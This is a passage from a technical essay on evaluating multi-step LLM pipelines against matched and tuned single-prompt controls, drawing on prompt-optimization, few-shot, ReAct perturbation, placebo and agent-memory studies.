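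That 6.7-point loss deserves less weight than the 28.8-point gain, because Huang and colleagues kept the original self-correction prompts, which Madaan and colleagues had written to repair much weaker drafts. A loop retuned for good drafts might not make them worse. Either way, a single call could achieve most of what the loop seemed to achieve.

A control that copied only a pipeline's worked examples would miss a problem like this, because the single call lacked an instruction. Rules about the form of the answer can matter just as much. *FAPO* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that automatically edits a pipeline's prompts. In one test, on HotpotQA, an answer counted only if it matched the reference exactly. GPT-4.1-mini started at 39.2% on the validation questions. A rule to keep answers short raised that to 65.7%, and a rule to always give an answer raised it to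 70.3%. If a pipeline's last step contains the first rule and the plain prompt does not, the pipeline could lead by 26 points without any contribution from its structure.

### From the pipeline's prompts to a single prompt

A researcher can build the control in six steps:

1. Save the exact text that the model receives at every step of the pipeline. List each example, definition, rule and format instruction in it, including any that a software framework adds.
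2. Write one prompt with the same content. Leave out only text that makes no sense without the steps, such as an instruction to wait for the planner.
3. Divide the labelled cases at random into a pool of possible examples, a development set and a test set.
4. On the development set, compare versions of the single prompt that differ in the number, selection, order and format of the examples. Include a version with no examples.
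5. Tune the pipeline's prompts on the same development set, with the same effort.
6. Freeze both systems, evaluate them once on the test set, and publish the prompts with the result for every case.

Both the matched prompt from step 2 and the tuned prompt from step 4 are worth running on the test set. The matched prompt uses the same text as the pipeline, so it comes closest to isolating the effect of structure. The tuned prompt is the best single prompt the researcher could find, so it is more useful to a builder, who wants to know whether any single prompt would be enough.

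An example in a pipeline often shows only one step, as in the reflection-grading study. To match these examples in the control, the researcher can write each case out in full, with the input, every intermediate decision in order, and the final answer. Five steps with three different examples each would then become 15 cases in one prompt. Some cases may lack intermediate decisions, which the researcher has to fill in by hand or take from a successful run of the pipeline. A shorter version with only inputs and final answers is also worth trying, in case the intermediate decisions distract the model.

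### Number, selection, order and format

The few-shot control can start with the same number of examples as the pipeline uses, but a single prompt may work best with more or fewer. Long context windows have room for hundreds of examples, so the candidates should include a prompt of that size if enough labelled cases exist. A prompt this large seems most promising where the labels follow conventions that are hard to put into words. However, the model has to read every example again on every call, so a very long prompt may cost more than a short pipeline.

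Even hundreds of labelled cases may not cover a task. Kassianik and colleagues tested models on a security benchmark that sorts descriptions of software vulnerabilities into 263 categories. They had 173 labelled cases for development, fewer than one per category. Their tool wrote rules, rather than adding examples, for the categories GPT-5 most often confused, and accuracy on 827 test cases rose from 72.1% to 76.1%. For a smaller model, Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, extra rules made the answers harder to extract, and the best prompt, which was two lines long, raised accuracy from 63.9% to 71.0%. A prompt tuned for one model can therefore be a weak control for another.

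A fixed set of examples is the easiest to publish and repeat, and if the pipeline uses one, the matched prompt should contain the same cases. But a lucky or unlucky set can decide the comparison, so it helps to draw several random sets and report how much the score varies. Retrieval picks the solved cases most similar to each new question, which makes good use of a large pool but also adds scaffolding to the control. If the pipeline retrieves examples from a pool, the control should draw on the same pool. If it does not, a retrieval version of the control still shows how much one simple component can improve the score.

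Correct examples can still lower a model's accuracy. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) tested this on logic problems with eight examples in the prompt. The experimenters added distracting material to the examples and shuffled their premises, but left the reasoning and answers correct. On the hard problems, accuracy fell by 9.3% for Qwen2.5-14B and 4.9% for the larger Qwen2.5-72B, while stronger recent models stayed within about 2% of their original scores. Careless examples therefore weaken the control most when the model is small, and researchers often choose small models for pipeline experiments because they are cheap to run.

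The order of the examples is easy to change, and testing a few random orders on the development set will show whether it matters. The position of other text in the prompt can matter too. In *The Curse of CoT* (2025), accuracy generally fell as filler text between the examples and the answer grew longer, and it rose substantially when the reasoning was moved from that position to before the examples. Examples and step-by-step reasoning can therefore interfere with each other, so the candidates should include prompts with only examples and prompts with only reasoning.

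Changing only the prompt format can shift a score by more than the gain reported for most pipelines. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) took the instructions from HELM, a standard set of benchmarks, and put them into the prompt template of DSPy, a framework for building and tuning pipelines. They added no examples and no request to reason. The average across six models and seven benchmarks rose only from 60.5% to 61.4%, but Llama 3.3 70B rose from 40.4% to 55.8% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 84.0% to 77.3% on GSM8K. Some of the HELM scores came from its public leaderboard, so other differences in the setup may have contributed. Still, a researcher who uses different templates for the pipeline and the control cannot tell whether a 10-point difference comes from the pipeline's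 structure or the prompt's layout.

### How the development set can mislead

Every choice on the development set is a chance to pick a prompt that was merely lucky. Suppose a researcher tests k prompts that are all equally good, with true accuracy p, on n cases. If their errors are independent, the best of them will score about

p + c_k √(p(1 − p)/n),

where c_k is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.87 for 20 prompts. With p = 0.6 and 50 cases, the winner will appear to be 13 points better than it is. With 500 cases, the figure is four points. The candidates all face the same questions, which makes their errors similar and the real inflation smaller.

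*Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) reports gaps much larger than that. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, the prompt Chen selected for GPT-4.1-mini scored 96.7% on a small validation set and 51.5% on the test set. How the validation set was drawn mattered as well as its size. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, Chen selected one prompt for Qwen3-8B using the first 15 of 45 validation problems and another using a random 15. The first prompt scored higher than the second in validation (73.3% against 66.7%) but lower on the test set (46.0% against 55.3%).

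An overfitted control can be worse than no tuning at all. In Aali and colleagues' experiment, a prompt optimizer had 35 training and 35 validation questions for MMLU-Pro, a test of reasoning across many subjects. With Llama 3.3 70B, the optimized prompt scored 56.5% on the test, while a plain instruction to reason step by step scored 68.5%. A pipeline could beat the optimized prompt by 12 points and still be no better than the plain instruction. The simplest prompts should therefore stay in the comparison to the end.

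### Letting a program search for the prompt

Automatic prompt optimization makes the control stronger and the tuning easier to document. *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) gives a formula that covers many of the methods:

pₜ₊₁ = Π[pₜ ⊕ ρ(pₜ, φₜ)].

Here pₜ is the current prompt and φₜ is the feedback from running it. The function ρ proposes a change, ⊕ applies the change, and Π decides whether to keep the result. Most optimizers repeat this cycle many times, with new test runs for each proposal. That paper's method instead derives its changes in a single pass over a fixed set of earlier runs.

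GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) is a common choice for tuning the prompts in a pipeline. It keeps a pool of candidates, each a full set of prompts. In every round, it picks a candidate and runs it on a small batch of training cases. A language model then reads the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as compiler errors, and rewrites the instructions for one step. If the new version does better on the same batch, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on a larger validation set. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average score on the validation set.

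GEPA has an unusual rule for picking which candidate to improve. A candidate is eligible if it has the top score on at least one validation case and no other candidate dominates it, even if its average is not the best. Its chance of selection grows with the number of cases on which it leads. This keeps the search from using its whole budget on one early success. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, the rule produced an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always improving the current best candidate.

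Across six benchmarks with GPT-4.1 mini, the optimizer GEPA raised the average score from 53.0 to 65.2 without changing the pipelines' structure. A researcher who tunes only one side of a comparison can therefore create or hide a difference of about 12 points. The researcher should run the same optimizer on the single-prompt control and on the pipeline.

GEPA writes instructions without searching for examples, yet it beat MIPROv2, an optimizer that searches for both and averaged 58.7. Agrawal and colleagues also ran MIPROv2 without examples, and it averaged 57.1, so examples added only 1.5 points. The effect varied widely between benchmarks. Examples raised the score on HotpotQA from 38.0 to 58.0 but lowered it on PUPA, a test of protecting private information, from 91.9 to 83.4. In *ADOPT* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the optimizer tunes each step of a pipeline separately, and adding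 examples to the instruction search raised accuracy from 0.67 to 0.69 on HotpotQA and from 0.69 to 0.71 on the fact-checking benchmark HoVer.

The line between instructions and examples is also less clear in optimized prompts. One of GEPA's HotpotQA instructions includes a sample search query about the population of the Madeira archipelago, which works as an example. *LLM-AutoDiff* (Yin and Wang, 2025) keeps instructions, output format and examples as separate parts of the prompt, so that feedback can target the part that caused an error. This separation would also help researchers report what the search changed.

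A strong control can be cheap and does not always need an elaborate optimizer. Chen's method repeatedly shows a model a few random solved cases, asks it to write a prompt for the task, and tests the prompt on validation cases, then keeps the best prompt. On GPT-4.1-mini, this method and GEPA both averaged 61.14 across six benchmarks, up from 50.20 for the original prompts. Chen's method needed an average of 1,761 runs and $7.70 per benchmark, while GEPA needed 3,936 runs and $11.34. The averages matched because differences on individual benchmarks cancelled out. GEPA was six points ahead on HotpotQA, for instance, and five behind on HoVer. The results also come from single runs, so they do not show that the two methods are equally good.

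### Prompts first, structure second

Kassianik and colleagues' tool, FAPO, applies the logic of the control while it builds the pipeline. It starts with prompt edits, and it changes settings or adds steps only if the edits stop helping and the failures point to a cause that prompts are unlikely to fix. To diagnose failures, FAPO uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run the pipeline and record the output of every step, then looks for the step where each failure began. For example, the problem is probably structural if a search step found none of the necessary evidence, but a prompt edit will probably fix a right answer that has extra words around it.

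Kassianik and colleagues compared FAPO with GEPA on six benchmarks, starting both from the same pipelines and prompts. The table gives averages over GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 3-12B.

| Benchmark | Original prompts | GEPA (prompts only) | FAPO | What FAPO changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 49.7 | 61.8 | 68.3 | Prompts |
| LiveBench-Math | 37.6 | 52.6 | 62.0 | Prompts |
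| AIME | 32.6 | 36.6 | 33.6 | Prompts |
| Papillon (privacy) | 74.4 | 90.7 | 94.9 | Prompts |
| HoVer | 31.7 | 48.5 | 83.8 | Prompts and structure |
| IFBench | 28.3 | 48.5 | 80.7 | Prompts and structure |

On the first four benchmarks, FAPO's prompt edits alone raised the score by 16 points on average, although they barely helped on AIME. For HoVer and IFBench, Kassianik and colleagues do not report FAPO's score just before it changed the structure, which is needed to separate the effect of prompt edits from that of structural changes. GEPA's score is the nearest substitute, and it accounts for 18.5 of the 52.2 points that FAPO gained on these two benchmarks, or about 35%. That may be too low, because FAPO's prompt edits beat GEPA's by 4.3 points on the other four. With the same advantage here, prompts would account for about 44%.

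So structure, in a broad sense, seems to have mattered on these two benchmarks. On HoVer, FAPO gave the model more evidence by adding rounds of search and running several queries per round. On IFBench, it added ordinary code that forces the answer to obey the stated constraints. In the scaffolding-gain formula, much of this counts as extra information and tools. A fair control for IFBench would be a single call followed by the same constraint-enforcing code, which might recover a good part of the gain.

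FAPO's score for Gemma on IFBench also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 28.8 points over three trials. Kassianik and colleagues explain that FAPO found a structural fix in some trials but only edited prompts in others.

In *Multi-Agent Design*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that a pipeline can still outperform a tuned prompt. They tuned a single agent with MIPROv2, then tuned small groups of agents, searched for the best arrangement of these groups, and finally tuned all the prompts together. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the average over eight tasks was 65.3 for an untuned single agent and 78.8 for the final system. The three stages after the single agent added about six, three and two points, so the tuned single agent must have scored roughly 68, about 11 points below the final system.

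Those 11 points are not all due to structure. The final system could use up to ten agents, and on programming tasks the search could add a tool that runs code. Most arrangements did not help once the prompts were good. On HotpotQA, only debate beat the tuned single agent, by 3%, and the others made no difference or lowered the score. On a set of competition mathematics problems, tuning one agent's prompt raised accuracy more per token than adding agents with standard prompts.

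### When examples hurt

All of this assumes that examples help a single prompt, or at least do no harm. That may be false for models trained to reason before they answer. In Aali and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 73.2% with a plain prompt and no examples, and 73.1% with examples from either of two search methods. Examples also added little for models without such training once the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Across all six models, asking for this reasoning raised the average from 61.4% to 66.2%, and searching for examples (and, in one method, instructions) raised it to only 66.3%. The searches used at most three examples per prompt, so larger sets might have done more.

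Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *From Harm to Help* that all five open reasoning models they tested did worse on AIME 2025 and GPQA with few-shot examples than with none. For each question, they added the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000 to the prompt, with long, high-quality solutions. The losses grew with the number of examples. On AIME, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three by up to 35%. On GPQA, the losses were 1 to 5% with one example and 4 to 8% with three.

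Similarity seems to have caused some of the damage. In one case, the solved problem and the new one both involved the digits 1 to 8, and the model copied a step that did not fit the new problem. In other cases, the model did not adopt a method that would have worked. Wang, Liang and colleagues note that DeepSeek evaluated its R1 model without examples because it suspected they would lower the score, and that OpenAI advises against chain-of-thought prompts for its reasoning models.

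These results may not carry over to every task. The largest model in the test had 32 billion parameters, and AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the smallest losses there amount to about two problems. The examples were also long solutions to hard problems. A short example that shows how graders apply a label gives the model information it cannot work out by reasoning, so such examples may well remain useful for classification and grading.

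If examples hurt the single prompt, a few-shot control makes the pipeline look better than it is. The difference S₁₁ − S₀₁ would then credit structure with avoiding damage that the researcher caused by adding examples. In that situation, the right control is the best single prompt, with or without examples, and the pipeline deserves the same freedom:

max(S₁₀, S₁₁) − max(S₀₀, S₀₁).

The researcher chooses each maximum on the development set and computes the difference on the test set. The four scores are still worth reporting because readers need them to compute the interaction.

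Wang, Liang and colleagues' remedy may be a case of this. Their pipeline prompts the model to compare the solved problem with the new one and extract a general lesson, then to solve the new problem without seeing the example. With this pipeline, GPT-4.1 scored 48.0% on AIME 2025, up from 34.0% when answering directly. Direct answering was the fairer baseline for the open reasoning models, because a few-shot baseline would have made the gain look even larger.

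### No one can prove that a baseline is the best possible

A defender of a pipeline can always say that its rivals were tuned enough, and a critic can always say that a better single prompt exists. Nobody can search every possible prompt, so the critic can never be refuted. But the pipeline's prompts are not the best possible either. A comparison can only show the difference at a given level of effort:

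G(b) = S_pipeline(b) − S_single(b),

where b is the tuning budget that each side received. Huang and colleagues ask for this when they recommend "equal efforts" in designing the prompts for the first answer and for self-correction.

Chen's results on HoVer show how much the number of runs can matter. With 620 runs, his simple method reached 45.67 on GPT-4.1-mini, four points below the 49.67 that GEPA reached with 7,051. With 7,068 runs, the simple method reached 54.67, five points above GEPA. Both methods tune the same pipeline here, so this is not a test of structure, but unequal effort can distort such a test in the same way when an author spends weeks on a pipeline and an afternoon on its baseline.

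Equal effort has no single measure. On HotpotQA, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that GEPA used fewer tokens than the optimizer MIPRO (4.7 million against 11.8 million) but took longer (3.9 hours against 2.3). One run of a pipeline also costs more than one run of a single prompt, so an equal budget buys the single prompt more attempts. An equal budget is closer to a builder's real choice, but an equal number of attempts gives both sides the same chance of a lucky result on the development set. Chen recommends reporting runs, tokens and dollars alongside accuracy, which lets readers make either comparison. For manual tuning, reporting the number of versions tried is a reasonable substitute.

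If the prompts are published, a critic who thinks a better single prompt exists can write one and run it on the same cases. One success is enough to overturn the claim that the task needs a pipeline. Huang and colleagues overturned the CommonGen-Hard result this way, by adding a sentence that was missing from the original prompt. Kassianik and colleagues state FAPO's limit of 50 variants or ten rounds per trial and print several prompts from before and after optimization, so others can test their results in the same way.

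It also helps to show how the control's score changed during the search. If the score was still rising when the budget ran out, as it must have been in Chen's first HoVer run, the control needs more work. The scores should come from cases not used to choose the prompt. When Chen tripled the budget on LiveBench-Math, accuracy rose on the validation questions but fell on the held-out ones.

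## Testing the examples inside the pipeline

The controls so far put the pipeline's examples in a single prompt. A researcher can also keep the pipeline's steps and change its examples. If the pipeline then loses its lead, its structure alone cannot have produced that lead.

Removing the examples from the pipeline measures their effect there, S₁₁ − S₁₀ in the notation of the crossed experiment. Altering them instead helps show what the model takes from them. Neither change measures the effect of structure, S₁₁ − S₀₁, because every run has the structure.

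### Five ways to change the examples

| Change | What the model loses | A likely reading if the score falls | A likely reading if the score holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the examples | Everything in them, including the answer format | The pipeline needs something in the examples, perhaps only the format | The model knows the task already, or learns about it elsewhere in the pipeline |
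| Use examples of another task | A solution that fits the new case | The pipeline depends on close matches | The general format or procedure is enough |
| Rename the objects | Words that the example and the new case share | The model relies on literal overlap | The model follows the procedure |
| Give wrong labels | The correct link between input and answer | The model learns the task from the labels | The model relies on prior knowledge, or takes only the format and topic from the examples |
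| Insert placebo text | The useful content, but not the length or position | The content helped, or the placebo did harm | The content added nothing measurable |

These readings can be wrong if labelled cases also reach the pipeline by another route. Liu, Yu and He (2024), in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, had GPT-4o write rules for sorting cases into two classes, such as truthful and untruthful hotel reviews. One method wrote the rules in a single call, and another revised them over several rounds. The best rule from the single call was right on 68.56% of test cases with 30 labelled examples in the prompt and 68.62% without them. For the multi-step method, the figures were 70.20% and 70.38%. The revision rounds added about 1.7 points with or without the examples, and the examples did not improve accuracy for either method.

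The multi-step method still used labelled data after the examples were removed from the prompt, because it ranked its rules by their accuracy on a labelled validation set. The result therefore shows that the pipeline could do without the examples in the prompt, but not that it could do without labelled data. Liu, Yu and He also flipped the labels and found that the model's prior knowledge was hard to override. This is plausible for hotel reviews and unhealthy comments, which GPT-4o had learned a lot about in training. Wrong labels would probably do more damage on a task with unusual labelling conventions.

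### ReAct with other examples

The best-known test of this kind concerns ReAct, a method in which the model alternates between written thoughts and actions. Its inventors reported that adding thoughts raised the success rate of Google's PaLM model from 45% to 71% on AlfWorld, a text game in which an agent finds household objects and then, for instance, heats or moves them. The game has six types of task, and the ReAct prompt contains two solved games of the same type as the new one.

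Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, kept the loop of actions and observations and changed the two examples. They ran two GPT-3.5 models on 134 games, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on 60. A later version of the study, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added a second version of GPT-4 and a control whose examples contain actions and observations but no thoughts. The table gives the percentage of games solved.

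| Model | No thoughts | ReAct | All thoughts first | Placebo thoughts | Synonyms | One example from another task | Both from another task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 1.6 | 28.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.0 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 47.6 | 17.9 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 (0314) | – | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 13.3 | 16.6 | 0 |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 3.3 |
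| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 6.6 |

(The first version gives 44.7 for GPT-3.5-Instruct with ReAct.)

Verma and colleagues tested whether thoughts need to alternate with actions by collecting all the guidance from each example into one thought before the first action. This raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score from 27.6% to 46.6%. The other GPT models also improved, but Claude's score dropped by 6.6 points. A version that also replaced specific names with phrases like "the object" did less well but still matched or beat ReAct on most of the GPT models.

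Other variants changed the content of the thoughts. One, the placebo, replaced every thought with an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step. Three of the five models did better with the placebo than with real thoughts, GPT-3.5-Instruct did somewhat worse, and Claude fell from 56.6% to 30.0%. Reversing the order of the sentences within each thought made little difference.

Examples with two failed actions raised the older GPT-4's success rate from 23.3% to 50.0%, which Verma and colleagues take as a sign that weak guidance works as well as strong guidance. However, the prompt they print for this variant also omits the thoughts, so it changes two things at once. The later control suggests that omitting the thoughts mattered more, at least for the newer GPT-4, which solved 60% of games with the failed actions and 70% with neither thoughts nor failures.

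Scores changed most when both examples came from another type of task. Claude fell from 56.6% to 6.6%, and the older GPT-4 from 23.3% to zero. Adding pointless repeated actions to the examples and changing their goal location lowered no model's score by more than about ten points. Examples that went straight to the object helped both versions of GPT-4 a great deal but hurt the other models. With six examples, one for each type of task, scores stayed within about seven points of ReAct's, although the examples did not fit in GPT-3.5-Instruct's context.

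### Does the collapse mean that the structure adds nothing?

Verma and colleagues concluded that ReAct's performance comes from the similarity between the examples and the new task, not from alternating thoughts with actions or from what the thoughts contain. The swap supports the claim about similarity. It shows that the ReAct loop is not sufficient on its own, since an agent with the full loop but the wrong examples solves almost nothing.

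It does not show that the structure adds nothing when the examples are right. Claude's fall to 6.6% would look the same whether an agent without thoughts solved 20% of games with matching examples or 57%. The control without thoughts supplies the missing score. If we treat the thoughts as the structure under test, their effect was:

- GPT-3.5-Turbo: −6.7 points (±11)
- GPT-3.5-Instruct: +6.7 (±12)
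- GPT-4 (0613): −43.3 (±16)
- Claude 3 Opus: +13.3 (±18)

These intervals treat the runs as independent samples, and only the GPT-4 interval excludes zero. The evidence against the thoughts is therefore strong for GPT-4 and inconclusive for the other three models. Even this control keeps the loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again, so the study doesn't test whether that loop helps.

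The collapse may have a simpler cause. The prompts do not list the commands that the game accepts, so the model has to learn them from the examples. For heating tasks, Verma and colleagues used examples of placing an object, which contain no command for heating. A model might understand the task and still fail because it cannot guess the right wording. Claude and GPT-3.5-Turbo did as well with one matching example as with two, which fits this explanation because a single matching example would show the necessary command.

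Two smaller tests count against the missing-vocabulary explanation. GPT-3.5-Instruct fell from 52% to 9% when it had to place two objects and the examples placed only one, although those examples showed every command it needed. It also fell from 18% to zero on placing tasks when the examples involved heating an object and then placing it. Each test used a single task type, so perhaps 20 games. Adding a list of commands to the prompt while keeping the mismatched examples would help separate missing vocabulary from a failure to generalize, but Verma and colleagues do not report that run.

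The synonym test has a plainer flaw, because the replacement meant to rename objects, such as "fridge" to "refrigerator", also changed letters inside other words. In the printed prompt, "open" became "oballpointpen" and "potato" became "saucepanato". The example therefore gave the model an invalid command for opening things, which could account for much of GPT-3.5-Turbo's fall to 1.6%. GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude lost only a few points with the garbled text. When a script alters examples, reading the altered prompt before running it can catch such errors.

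With 60 games, the interval for a difference between two scores near 50% is about ±18 points. Claude lost 50 points from the swap, which is far outside that range, and 27 from the placebo, which is also significant (±17). It lost 6.6 from moving the thoughts, which is not significant. Bhambri and colleagues' 95% intervals are as wide as one would expect from 100 games, but neither of their stated sample sizes is 100, so it is safer to recompute them.

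### Later models

The later version of the study added GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and both scored zero on AlfWorld in every condition. GPT-4o put justifications before its actions, and the game could not parse the combined text. Those zeros are very weak evidence about planning. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 88% on AlfWorld with a similar loop, separate prompts for reasoning and acting, and 18 human examples to draw on.

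Bhambri and colleagues also tried WebShop, a simulated online shop. No model scored above 8% in any condition, whereas PaLM scored 40% in the original work. They suggest that their randomly drawn shopping requests were less similar to the examples, which would fit their theory. But scores this low leave too little room for a prompt change to show an effect.

More recent evidence is more favorable to written reasoning. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, trained agents on AlfWorld and two other environments to reason before each action, then compared them with the same models forced to act immediately. Reasoning led to better actions throughout training, but its advantage did not grow, because the models also got better at choosing an action directly from the prompt.

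Liu, Wang and colleagues also perturbed the reasoning itself, replacing it with a random passage that supported a different action. Later in training, the models more often ignored the false reasoning and kept their original action. This agrees with the 2024 finding that much of an agent's behaviour depends on the rest of its prompt. They did not repeat the example swaps, though, so the collapse has been shown only in one game, with models from early 2024.

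### Placebos have side effects

A placebo text is supposed to keep the length and layout of the original while removing its useful content. This splits the effect of adding text T in two, with P as the placebo:

S(T) − S(nothing) = [S(P) − S(nothing)] + [S(T) − S(P)].

The first bracket is the effect of adding text to the prompt, and the second is the effect of what that text contains. The split is informative only if the placebo resembles the real text in every way except its usefulness.

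Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, tested "skills", reusable files of instructions, worked examples and notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written for four kinds of data work. He compared them with a guide to setting up office supplies that had the same layout and a length within 1% of the real skill's. Nine model configurations passed 68.3% of 56 tasks without a skill, 67.5% with the real skill and 66.9% with the office guide. Adding only the worked examples to the core instructions also made no reliable difference. Huang calls the office guide a control and "not a harmless placebo", since irrelevant instructions can still change what a model does.

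*Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) shows how large that effect can be. In one condition a model solved each problem afresh, and in another it first read about 18,700 tokens of candidate solutions. The placebo was a prompt of similar length containing good solutions to other problems. It lowered accuracy by 16.4 points compared with a fresh attempt, and in 104 of the 192 wrong answers the model repeated, and perhaps copied, an answer to one of those other problems. The real candidates also lowered accuracy compared with a fresh attempt, but they would have looked slightly helpful if compared only with the placebo.

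*VibeMemBench* (2026), a benchmark of memory for coding agents, used everyday sentences with no software content as its placebo. The placebo replaced a short record of an earlier fix in the same code repository.

| Study | Real text | Placebo minus no text (points) | Real text minus placebo (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huang | Skill for data work | −1.4 | +0.6 |
| *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* | Candidate solutions | −16.4 | +4.5 |
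| *VibeMemBench*, deepseek-v4-pro | Record of an earlier fix | −3.4 | +3.4 |
| *VibeMemBench*, glm-5 | Record of an earlier fix | −0.7 | +3.1 |
| *VibeMemBench*, kimi-k2.7-code | Record of an earlier fix | −0.7 | +5.2 |

Only one placebo effect, the loss of 16.4 points, is clearly different from zero. Still, a report should include both baselines. The record for deepseek-v4-pro, for example, beat the placebo by 3.4 points but scored the same as an empty prompt.

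If the real text does no better than the placebo, the test may be unable to detect useful text. Huang acknowledges that he had no expert-written skill to check this. *SkillCenter* (2026) describes such a check, using 260 small tasks that depend on arbitrary conventions the model could not guess, such as invented checksums. Models solved none of the tasks without help or with a placebo, and between 72% and 100% with the relevant skill. On familiar programming tasks, skills retrieved by keyword did no better than a placebo. Text in the prompt seems to help most when it contains something the model does not know.

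Researchers can also keep the text the same and change the task. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) describes giving a model the same stored memory with three types of question. The memory helped on 36.0% of the questions it should help with, 6.8% of matched control questions and 9.4% of random ones. This avoids the need for a harmless placebo, but each type of question needs its own baseline without the memory because the types differ in difficulty.

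### Agents that write their own examples

So far the examples have come from the designer. Some pipelines collect their own, by storing past successes or lessons and retrieving them for later tasks. Sarukkai and colleagues built a simple system of this kind on GPT-4o-mini. On AlfWorld it works as follows:

1. The database starts with 18 solved games from human authors.
2. For a new training game, the system retrieves the six stored games with the most similar goals, and the model uses them to write a plan.
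3. The system retrieves passages from stored games that resemble the goal, the plan and what the agent first sees, and the model uses them to write a line of reasoning.
4. The system retrieves again, now searching by that reasoning instead of by what the agent sees. The model uses the new passages to choose an action and then to write its next line of reasoning, and this step repeats until the game ends.
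5. At the end, the game reports success or failure. The system stores the whole record of a success, including the plan and the reasoning, and discards failures.
6. After 3,500 training games, the database stays fixed, and the agent gets one attempt at each of 134 test games.

The control is the same agent with only the 18 human examples. It solved 73% of AlfWorld test games, while the agent with its own stored successes solved 89%. Most of that gain came in the first 100 training games, which brought the rate to 84%. Stored successes also raised the rate from 75% to 79% on InterCode-SQL, a set of database queries, and from 55% to 64% on Wordcraft, a game about combining elements.

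Both agents plan, reason, retrieve and act in the same way and use the same model, so the 16-point gain comes from the contents of the database. The comparison is an example perturbation that improves the examples and leaves the pipeline unchanged.

The choice among successful examples matters too. Sarukkai and colleagues gave each stored record τ a score,

Q(τ) = Σᵢ oᵢ fᵢ(τ) / Σᵢ fᵢ(τ),

where fᵢ(τ) is how often the system retrieved τ during task i, and oᵢ is 1 if the agent solved that task and 0 if it did not. They ran several databases in parallel and kept the record with the highest Q for each training task. This raised Wordcraft from 64% to 72%. Databases made from the lowest-scoring records did worse on AlfWorld and Wordcraft, even though every record in them was a success. Q is only a correlation, since a record can score well because the system retrieves it for easy tasks, but the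 comparison of whole databases does not have that problem.

To find out how much the human examples contributed to such a system, a researcher has to rerun the collection without them. Deleting them at the end is not enough, because they shaped the successes that followed. When the researchers started Wordcraft with an empty database, the agent still improved but had not caught up after 4,000 training tasks.

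### Giving the stored cases to a simpler agent

To learn whether the retrieval machinery is worth having, a researcher can freeze the database, pick one set of stored successes, and put that same set in the prompt for every test task. For a task with a single answer, this is an ordinary few-shot prompt. For a game, the control still has to act step by step, but it needs no search and no separate planner. Let H be the human examples and D the stored successes. The lead of the full system over a fixed prompt with human examples is then

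S(retrieval, D) − S(fixed, H) = [S(fixed, D) − S(fixed, H)] + [S(retrieval, D) − S(fixed, D)].

The first bracket is the value of better examples, and the second is the value of choosing among them for each decision (and of any other steps that the fixed prompt lacks). Sarukkai and colleagues did not include S(fixed, D) in their main experiments, but they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the cases in their best database and ran it without retrieving examples. It solved 96% of AlfWorld games, compared with 93% for the best retrieval agent, and also did better on Wordcraft but worse on SQL. Since the fine-tuned agent had no retrieval step, most of the value probably came from the cases.

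*VibeMemBench* comes closer to the missing control. It contains 111 coding tasks, each with a history of earlier work on the same repository. In one condition, the agent received a single short record of a useful earlier fix. In another, one of four memory systems processed the whole history and picked the record. The short record changed the share of solved tasks by 0 to 4.5 percentage points across five current models. With a memory system, the agent did no better than without memory in 11 of 12 pairings of system and model. In all 12, it did better with the short record than with the memory system.

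However, this comparison favours the short record. The benchmark's designers kept only tasks on which a record had helped another model, deepseek-v4-flash, and the model that wrote the records had seen the description of the new task. An ordinary stored case would have neither advantage. The gains are also uncertain because all five intervals include zero.

The memory systems often failed because of how they presented past experience. Many inserted long stretches of raw transcript, and deleting random lines from these recovered almost as many successes as deleting the lines that looked like stray instructions. Memory also hurt performance on tasks that the agent could already solve. *REM* (2026) similarly found that stored experience helped coding agents of middling ability but lowered the scores of the strongest ones by several points. Memory that improves one model's results may therefore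 worsen those of a stronger model.

### In-context learning or scaffolding?

If the memory is filled before the test and then stays fixed, a researcher can copy the stored cases into another prompt, just like the designer's examples. The gain from those cases is therefore in-context learning, even though a model wrote them. Selecting different cases for each question is scaffolding, and the second bracket above measures its contribution.

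The collection loop is best treated as a source of data. It gave Sarukkai and colleagues' agent 3,500 practice games with a reliable signal of success, while the control had only 18 human examples. A fair few-shot control should have access to everything the loop collected. Otherwise the pipeline gets credit for having more solved cases, and a builder could also get those by paying people to write them.

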